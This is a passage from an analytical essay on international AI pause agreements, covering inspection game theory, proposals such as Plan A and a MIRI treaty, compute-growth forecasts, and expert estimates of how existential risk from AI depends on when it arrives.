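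An inspection system that works at first can therefore become useless later in the pause. If inspectors need ten months to find a secret programme, they will find one that starts at the beginning of the pause before it catches up with the leader, but one that starts in month 12 will catch up before they find it.

### What inspections have to achieve, and what they may cost

Gan then asks when two governments would agree to pause voluntarily. The example gives each country these values, in arbitrary units.

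| Outcome for one country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances unanswered while the other pauses | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.6 |

Without inspections, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although both would get 2.5 if they both paused. Inspections change this because a country that learns of its rival's secret programme in time can restart its own. The cheat then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. The threat to restart is believable because the other country does better by racing than by waiting while it falls behind.

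On these values, cheating stops paying once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 percent. Let m be the average number of times a month that inspections would uncover a secret programme, and w the number of months in which the other country can still respond. The chance of a timely discovery is 1 − e^(−mw), so deterrence requires:

**m ≥ 0.383/w**

With 12 months to respond, m has to be at least 0.032, which means inspectors would have to take at most 31 months on average to find a secret programme. With six months, they would have to be twice as effective.

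Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, so it won't spend more than that on inspections. Gan sets the cost of inspections at 27 per unit of m, so m can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. With both limits, the shortest workable response time is 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to this in month 18.9. After that, inspections good enough to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth to either side.

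At the threshold for deterrence, a country that cheats would still succeed 68 percent of the time. It is deterred only in the weak sense that cheating is no better for it than complying. To catch 90 percent of secret programmes within 12 months, m would have to be about 0.19, more than three times the level either country would pay for in the example. A government that regards being overtaken as a disaster would probably want this stricter standard.

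### How much the dates depend on assumptions

The next table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change | Catch-up time needed | Last month in which both would agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| Both sides do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 5.4 months | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 3.4 months | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | 13.8 months | never |
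| Restarting takes one month | 7.9 months | 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.9 months | 10.9 |
| Follower's own research is 27 percent as fast as the leader's, not 13 | 6.9 months | 8.0 |
| Follower has the leader's compute but is six months behind | 6.9 months | never |

Matched safety research makes a joint pause safer. Each country then has less reason to cheat and more reason to pay for inspections. Halving the cost of inspections helps even more. In the example, the pause is planned to last 36 months, and by month 31.8 too little time remains for a secret programme to catch up before the scheduled restart.

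These dates depend almost entirely on assumptions. The decline in catch-up time follows from the takeoff model, which depends on a chosen rate of compute growth, a six-month lead and an initial catch-up time of 12 months. The cost of inspections is invented, and so are the catastrophe risks of 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Gan says that no evidence guides the values given to survival and to control over the future.

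The example also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that time shrinks too, and 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, the agreement lasts only until month 12.4.

With the risks from the takeoff scenario itself, however, the agreement fails at first. A race begun at the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, so a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than race. The leader's threat to race is therefore not believable, and no amount of inspection can deter the follower. Safety research makes a race less dangerous over time, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, and the agreement then works until month 10.4. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the threat is believable from the start, but a pause is worth so little that the agreement fails almost at once.

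The follower in the main example is also very weak. If it had a tenth of the leader's compute, which is closer to China's position, the agreement would last only until about month six, an estimate interpolated from Gan's results.

However, the example may overstate the follower's incentive to cheat, because it counts being overtaken during the pause as a defeat. A leader that waits the full 36 months while the follower cheats still finishes first, so if only the finish matters, this follower has little to gain by cheating.

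### Whether limits on chips would stop the clock

A limit on chip production would prevent an overhang and remove the cause of the shrinking response time. If the follower's compute never grows, Gan's equations give a catch-up time of about 15 months, however long the pause lasts. If chips stop accumulating only after the first year, the catch-up time settles at a little over 10 months. Both are well above the 6.9 months needed in the example.

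Slower compute growth would also help the agreement last. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year, which fits Gan's assumption for a company that is racing, but compute might grow less during a pause. If it grew 5.7-fold in two years, the upper estimate given earlier for the whole world, a follower that cheated in month 24 would need about 8.3 months to catch up instead of 5.7 months. The agreement in the example would then hold for nearly all of a three-year pause.

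But a fixed stock of chips doesn't help if the response time is already too short. A follower with as much compute as the leader and a six-month lag would still catch up in about five months. Chip limits also don't stop algorithms from improving, and a secret programme could use those improvements as soon as it started.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040, called Plan A, depends on a deal between rivals to pause together. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the group's scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without the deal.

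According to Gan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and both sides train only in audited clusters.

The plan lets the stock of compute grow. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, gives two reasons. Chips are easier for inspectors to guard than algorithms are, so progress that comes from chips is less likely to leak to a secret programme. Extra chips also let developers use safer but less efficient designs, such as models that reason in readable text instead of internal codes.

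Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that this growing stock would make a collapse of the deal far more dangerous. Under the deal, limits on software progress begin around 2030, and compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute speeds up an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about fivefold. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times as fast as without a deal. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast, so a process that would have taken a year might take a day.

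How much this matters depends on the risk without a deal. If a race would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster one can't be much worse. If the risk is about 10 percent because scarce compute would prevent an intelligence explosion, the stockpile could create a new danger.

Plan A proposes making the new compute easy to destroy. American data centres would go in Mongolia, near China, and Chinese ones in Canada, near the United States. If the deal failed, both countries would fall back on smaller stores of chips, in roughly the same ratio as before. The co-author expects that the owners would destroy the sites as they withdrew, because they couldn't defend them.

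Forethought doubts that governments would go through with striking a cheat's data centres, because they would lose their own in retaliation. The same fear stops countries from striking first with nuclear weapons. China would have a further reason to hesitate, since its compute would fall from about half of America's to a tenth. To prevent rapid rebuilding, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and many of the robots their economies had come to depend on.

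Forethought leans towards limiting hardware first and allowing slow progress in software. Its main argument is that governments could add compute later but would be very reluctant to destroy compute they already had. This seems the stronger position unless a secret programme is more likely than a collapse of the deal. The Plan A co-author thinks a collapse is more likely, putting the risk from secret projects at around 20 percent and citing a colleague's estimate that such a deal has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. At a constant rate, that is about 29 percent over a five-year pause.

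The same co-author puts the chance of a great future at 95 percent if Plan A goes as written, 50 percent with a ten-year slowdown that relies only on crude compute caps, and 20 percent with no slowdown. The first figure presumably assumes that the deal holds. All three are personal judgments, but they show how much the plan's supporters expect from the work done during a pause, not only from the extra time.

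Gan's 18.9 months can't be applied to Plan A's five-year pause. Compute would grow far more slowly between 2035 and 2040 than in Gan's example, and slower growth lets an agreement last longer. But China would have nearly caught up in compute, and companies would publish their algorithms, so neither country would have much of a lead as protection. The pause would also come at the end of takeoff, when research in Gan's model is ten times as productive as at the start.

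### A treaty that stops earlier

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, propose stopping sooner. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes an alliance led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs and limit dangerous research. People could keep using current, safe systems, and development would resume only when it could proceed without catastrophic risk.

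Stopping early gives other countries longer to respond if somebody cheats, because a secret programme that begins with weaker models has further to go before it becomes dangerous. Plan A's supporters would answer that an early stop also leaves safety researchers with weaker AI to help them, and that each year of waiting adds to the risk that the deal collapses. Plan A's co-author considers a complete shutdown worse for that reason.

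MIRI's proposal has no fixed restart date, which makes compute growth more important. In Gan's example, a scheduled restart eventually protects the leader because a rival that cheats late runs out of time. An open-ended pause never provides that protection. If chips kept accumulating, the response time would fall below any level the parties had chosen, so they would have to limit chips as well as training runs.

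### Restraint without inspectors

Rivals may sometimes hold back without a treaty. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety improves at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety. The firms can either race or advance only as fast as safety improves.

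Suppose that profits grow by 3 percent a month when both firms race, and that safety advances at half the racing speed. If both firms pace, advancing capability only as fast as safety, their profits grow by 1.5 percent a month. If the monthly risk of catastrophe is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, both firms do better by pacing when that risk exceeds 1.5 percent, the difference in profit growth. A firm might still gain by racing while the other paces, so a shared preference for pacing doesn't guarantee that both will keep to it.

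Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the hazard is low, while either racing or pacing can be stable when it is intermediate. When the hazard is high, pacing is stable but racing is not. Faster safety progress favours pacing, though it can't by itself rule out a race.

High danger therefore helps cooperation in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas it weakened the leader's threat in Gan's example. In Gan's game, a second party that joins the race adds to the risk, so a frightened country may prefer to wait. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the more advanced firm, so a firm that is catching up adds none until it takes the lead.

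Pacing is harder when firms hide new capabilities until they release them, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This is a serious problem between countries. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that its abilities are hard to measure precisely. Two governments could disagree in good faith about which of them was ahead. The paper also argues that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which would leave room for an agreement if the United States avoided provoking a race.

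### First steps in 2026

By late September 2026, more than 1,300 computer scientists had signed "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter that prompted the AI Futures Project's proposals for American regulation, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The letter asks for tools rather than an immediate pause. Given Gan's numbers, that is a sensible place to begin, because halving the cost of inspections extends the example agreement by almost 13 months.

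Governments have so far agreed to talk. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange is due by November. Governments can't use such a channel to count chips or find a secret programme, but it might help them respond sooner after a discovery. In Gan's example, each month cut from that delay extends the agreement by about four months.

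## Longer timelines that nobody chose

Advanced AI could also arrive late without any pause or treaty, because it proves harder to build than developers expect or because computing power grows more slowly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming that it arrives this century. The survey's definition of AGI is demanding, since the AI must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

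Nobody can break an involuntary delay by cheating, and the leader doesn't have to stop while its rivals keep working. But nobody sets the extra time aside for safety. In Gan's model, a pause lowers the risk much more if the company moves its research compute to safety work, and a company whose progress slows against its will has no particular reason to do that.

### Scarce compute and missing ideas

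Suppose top-expert AI arrives in 2040 because it needs 1,000 times as much compute as today's largest training run, and developers take until then to assemble that much. They use new chips as soon as they can get them, so no surplus builds up, and safety researchers get to study models of each intermediate size. The chips that trained the final system can run many copies of it, but there are no idle chips on which to run more.

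Now suppose the obstacle is a missing idea, which someone finds in 2040, and chips keep improving until then. At the historical rate of 30 percent a year, a dollar would buy about 39 times as much computing power in 2040 as in 2026. If the new method could have worked on 2026 hardware, its inventor could scale it up enormously within months. Sandberg warned about this sharp, late transition in 2010.

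As with a pause, the surplus would be smaller if investors lost interest, as they did in earlier "AI winters", and companies bought fewer chips.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that takeoff is probably slower on long timelines, for two reasons. First, AI can improve software faster than it can improve chip designs or build factories, and it will probably automate the software work first, so a later takeoff is more likely to depend on the slower processes. Second, if each improvement takes more work, progress is slower both before and after AGI. These reasons apply if timelines are long because compute is scarce or research gets steadily harder, but not if they are long because a single insight is missing.

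### How far slower compute growth might delay AI

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by time horizon. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months, while developers' compute also grew at a steady rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how time horizons would change if compute growth slowed.

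In their model, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by A, a measure of how much developers get from each unit of it. Better algorithms raise A, at a rate that depends on E, the compute developers spend on experiments:

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

Here λ shows how strongly extra experiments speed up progress, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. Compute therefore lengthens the time horizon both directly, through larger training runs, and indirectly, through better algorithms:

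**growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute**

Research compute includes compute for both training and experiments. The parameter ε is the percentage increase in time horizon from 1 percent more training compute, with algorithms unchanged. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45 and use a λ/β of about 0.95 from earlier work on OpenAI. With these values, ten times as much training compute lengthens the time horizon less than threefold if algorithms stay the same. Ten times as much compute for both training and experiments lengthens it nearly eightfold. If compute growth halves, each doubling of the time horizon takes twice as long.

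Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share nearly the same algorithms, so the theoretical model predicts that plotting time horizon against compute, both on logarithmic scales, will give a straight line with the same slope for each family. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95 percent after they adjusted for the fact that the Llama models were all trained on the same amount of text, regardless of size.

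The fit holds over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, though it levels off somewhat at the top. It supports the direct link between training compute and time horizon, but doesn't test the other half of the model, in which only experiments improve algorithms.

The forecast is based on OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, which imply that its compute growth will slow from about 2028. AI would then reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the same milestone would come seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because the easier ones arrive while compute is still growing fast. If the levelling off in the test is real, the delays are longer still, and a one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two.

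In the model, a shortage of researchers, human or artificial, doesn't limit progress, so software alone can't drive a takeoff. If human researchers were added to the equations, halving compute growth would cut the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50. But if AI starts doing most of the research before compute growth slows, the forecast no longer applies.

A slowdown like this would also lengthen takeoff, whereas a pause followed by a sprint shortens it. If compute in Gan's model doubled every 12 months instead of every six, and the same research still had to be done, takeoff would last about 22 months instead of 18. With no compute growth, it would last about 32 months.

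### Lead times and the record so far

Investors have their own reasons to slow down. They don't know what a system a thousand times larger would earn, so they are more likely to expand about tenfold, see whether it pays, and then decide again. Each step also takes longer than the one before. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands in about six months, but a data centre usually takes one to two years and a new chip factory four to five.

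Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying its model. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, its compute would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that until about 2035. Epoch AI says the effect could be smaller, since xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days and a government could shorten other projects by spending heavily in advance.

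Long lead times don't create a large stockpile of chips, because developers use each one when it arrives. Money can accumulate in the meantime if investors are waiting for proof that larger models are profitable. An impressive new model might prompt them to invest it all at once, but the factories and data centres would still take years to build.

Compute growth hasn't slowed yet. According to Epoch AI's later figures, OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than Epoch had earlier extrapolated, even after allowing for better chips. Shortages and delayed data centres suggest that the bottlenecks are real, but both forecasts put most of the slowdown in the years ahead.

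Recent data fit the link between compute and time horizons less well. In Whitfill and colleagues' data, OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, a little over threefold a year. At that ratio, fourfold annual growth in compute should have shortened the doubling time for time horizons from seven months to about six. But METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) put it at roughly four months.

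Something besides compute growth therefore seems to be speeding up progress, perhaps new ways of training models to reason or AI's help with research. If this continues, a compute slowdown would delay AI by less than Whitfill and colleagues forecast, but if it was a one-off gain, the old relation between compute growth and progress may return.

The slowdown may also come too late to affect some of these milestones. In 2026 METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the longest horizon METR's tasks can reliably measure. A working month is about 167 hours, so if the horizon doubles every four months, AI would reach a one-month horizon around the middle of 2027.

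### Who would build AI in ten or twenty years

If AI arrives later, more developers may be able to build dangerous systems. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese pointed out that once one large company can afford to build superintelligence, others will soon be able to afford it too, because hardware gets cheaper. He expected more developers to intensify the race and make agreements harder to reach. Small projects might have no money for a safety team, and inspectors would find them harder to spot. In the worst case, anyone could build superintelligence on a personal computer.

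If chips keep becoming 30 percent more cost-effective each year, hardware that costs $10 billion today would cost about $700 million in ten years and about $50 million in 20. Better algorithms would lower the price further. But cheap hardware lets many developers build advanced AI when it first becomes possible only if the obstacle is a missing idea, in which case hundreds of organisations may already own enough hardware when somebody publishes it. If the obstacle is compute, the richest developer gets there first and few others can afford to follow at once, whether the year is 2030 or 2045.

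McAleese considered encouraging large companies to buy more hardware so that one of them would build superintelligence first, but he recognized that this could make it arrive sooner. He thought it might be better to slow hardware progress, which would delay superintelligence while keeping its possible builders few and visible. Long lead times would have some of the same effect without anyone planning it.

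Longer timelines may also change which country leads. Forethought expects the United States to be ahead if AI automates AI research by 2027, but thinks China is about as likely as the United States to lead by 2045. By then, China may be able to make advanced chips without foreign suppliers. A later takeoff would probably also depend more on building chips and factories, which China may be able to do faster.

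With longer timelines, governments and the public would have more experience with AI. Officials could use weaker systems to make better decisions, and researchers could use them to improve defences against disease. But others could use them to spread misinformation or make biological weapons. Forethought weakly expects the benefits of this wider use to outweigh the harm.

Governments would also have had longer to act. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 75 percent chance by 2034.

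The number of people working on safety may grow as well. According to Forethought, the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. If that growth continued, the community would be two to six times as large after eight years and roughly six to 55 times as large after 18. Few movements keep growing that long, and Forethought warns that the community could lose its resources or drift from its aims.

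### Whether present conditions favour an early arrival

In 2023, people on online forums debated whether the world was already in an unusually good position to build AGI. Those who thought so pointed out that there were only a handful of frontier developers, all Western, and that most acknowledged the danger. Training also needed so much compute that everyone could tell who was doing it. Later there might be more companies, including Chinese ones, under more commercial pressure and less concerned about safety. One commenter added that AI didn't yet run household robots or armies, so a misaligned system would have fewer machines to control.

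A critic of OpenAI replied that many safety-conscious employees had already left the company, so its chief executive's warnings were weak evidence of caution. Another contributor thought the United States was several years ahead of China and that American companies were mainly racing one another. He thought the argument about China mattered when choosing between AGI in 30 years and AGI sooner, but not if AGI was only ten years away. His estimate of the American lead is now out of date, since measurements from 2026 put it at months. That weakens the case for hurrying to preserve Western control, because there is much less of a lead to preserve.

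Supporters of longer timelines also argued that some safety research has to happen in sequence because each result builds on earlier ones. Researchers can do much of this work without powerful systems, for example by studying how very small models work internally. One contributor cited an estimate that the technical safety field was growing by 28 percent a year, which would make it 12 times as large after a decade. He would have slowed AI immediately if he could, but he was less sure about stopping it for five years, and he probably wouldn't have gone back in time to prevent the founding of OpenAI or DeepMind.

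One participant tentatively reached the opposite conclusion to Altman, preferring long timelines with a fast takeoff because long timelines would give researchers time to solve the technical problem. A slow takeoff would allow more trial and error but give competitors longer to pressure one another into releasing unsafe models. Someone replied that a slow takeoff would bring warning accidents, which could persuade governments and companies to stop rushing. The first participant accepted this but doubted that better government would make up for the longer competition.

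Another commenter tried to settle the question with a calculation that assumes two equally likely kinds of world. In the first, alignment is very hard and takeoff is fast whatever companies do, so accelerating AI lowers the odds of survival from 1 percent to zero. In the second, alignment is only tricky and overhangs matter a great deal, so acceleration raises the odds from 5 to 50 percent. Averaged over both, humanity's chance of survival is about 25 percent with acceleration and 3 percent without it.

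Nearly all of that advantage comes from assuming that acceleration makes humanity ten times as likely to survive in the easier world. If humanity had a 55 percent chance of surviving in that world without acceleration, waiting would be better. Gan's results don't suggest that avoiding an overhang would help that much.

### Forethought's comparison of 2027, 2035 and 2045

Forethought's 2026 note compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research (the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045) to help people decide which to prepare for. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good, so the appendix estimates how good the future would be for each date if no takeover happens.

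Two contributors, Mia and Will, each guessed humanity's chances of clearing four obstacles. Each probability in the table assumes humanity has already cleared the obstacles above it.

| Obstacle cleared | Mia: 2027, 2035, 2045 | Will: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls almost everything | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80%, 87%, 80% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97%, 96%, 95% | 99%, 97%, 96% |
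| Enough people with power have good values | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 20%, 14% |
| Society reflects and bargains well | 50%, 55%, 40% | 35%, 42%, 40% |
| Value of the future, out of 1 | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

The last row is the product of the four probabilities. On these figures, the future is worth about 30 to 50 percent more if AI automates research by 2035 than if it does so by 2027, and about 55 to 90 percent more than if it does so by 2045. The appendix gives Mia's product for 2045 as 0.14, but her probabilities multiply to 0.16. Correcting this lowers her estimate of the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from about 90 percent to about 75 percent.

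Mia's figure for concentrated power shows how much judgment goes into a single entry. For 2027, she gave China a 10 percent chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country, and the United States 85 percent. She put the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 50 percent if China gained that advantage and 22 percent if the United States did. The combined risk is about 24 percent, mostly from an American coup. By 2045, she gave China a 50 percent chance of a decisive advantage and the United States 35 percent, and most of the risk comes from China.

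Mia called several of her other numbers "illegible guesses". Forethought adds that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the short timeline first. The two contributors' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they worked together and one credits the other with an argument.

The calculation treats a future as almost worthless unless it comes close to the best possible one, so its results are not survival odds. Humanity could fail to choose the best values and still live well for a very long time, which most people would count as survival. The first two obstacles are closer to existential catastrophes, though some of the disasters they cover would leave survivors who could recover.

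Multiplying only those two gives Mia odds of 74, 77 and 71 percent for 2027, 2035 and 2045, and Will odds of 79, 84 and 76 percent. The advantage of 2035 shrinks to 4 to 6 percent over 2027 and 8 to 10 percent over 2045. Most of the large differences in Forethought's figures therefore come from guesses about values and public reasoning.

The odds of survival also depend on the risk of AI takeover, which the appendix leaves out. Forethought thinks takeover is less likely on longer timelines, because takeoff is probably slower and more people will have worked on safety, but it gives no numbers. If the risk of takeover is 20 percent with automation by 2035, then on Mia's first two figures, 2045 would offer better odds of survival if the risk fell below about 14 percent. Ten more years of safety research could plausibly reduce it that much, so Forethought's preference for 2035 doesn't mean that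 date gives humanity the best chance of survival.

### Forecasts of risk by arrival date

A few forecasts directly estimate how risk depends on when AGI arrives. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022) had these answers in late 2025.

| Arrival of AGI | Existential risk from AGI |
|---|---|
| 2025–2029 | 50% |
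| 2030–2039 | 28% |
| 2040–2059 | 16% |
| 2060–2099 | 15% |

Between the midpoints of these periods, risk falls by about 3 percentage points a year at first, then by 0.8 points, and finally by about 0.03. McAleese's guess of 1 point a year lies within that range, but the decline is much more uneven than he assumed. After the middle of the century, the yearly decline is also smaller than the yearly risk of other catastrophes, which his figures put at 0.08 percent, so waiting longer would slightly reduce the odds of survival.

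An informal forum poll found a similar decline among people who were much more worried. Their median risk estimate was about 75 percent if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2030, and about a third if it arrived after 2060. Nearly 40 people answered for both periods, and all but two gave the later one a lower risk.

One respondent, whose estimates fell only from 60 to 45 percent, thought the date mattered less. He gave humanity about an even chance overall. In 10 percent of possible worlds, he thought, alignment is easy and the date hardly matters. In another 20 percent, hard technical work succeeds without much help from governments, and extra time is most useful there. In a further 20 percent, success also requires coordinated slowing, and he wasn't sure a later start would help, since less cautious developers might be in the lead by then.

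None of these forecasts measures what a deliberate delay would achieve. People who imagine AGI in 2050 usually imagine that it was hard to build, so they also imagine gradual progress and a slow takeoff. If AGI is easy to build, halting research wouldn't bring the same advantages. But stopping for 20 years would show an ability to cooperate that the forecasters may not have had in mind.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about the speed of AI progress instead of the arrival date. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. If AI progress to 2030 is slow, the median expert gives a 2 percent chance that AI causes such a catastrophe by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figure is 10 percent. Experts explained that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. But part of the gap may be because, with slow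 progress, very capable AI would have fewer years to cause harm before 2100, or might not arrive by then.

These forecasts vary as much with the outcome asked about as with the date. In will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024), another Metaculus question, 142 forecasters gave a 2 percent chance of extinction within that period. An existential catastrophe need not kill everyone, and one that does may take longer than five years, but those differences hardly seem enough to explain the gap between 2 percent and 50. Forecasters also have little reason to be careful about extinction, because their forecasts could not be scored if it happened. The pattern of lower risk for later arrival in the date-based forecasts therefore deserves more weight than the exact probabilities.
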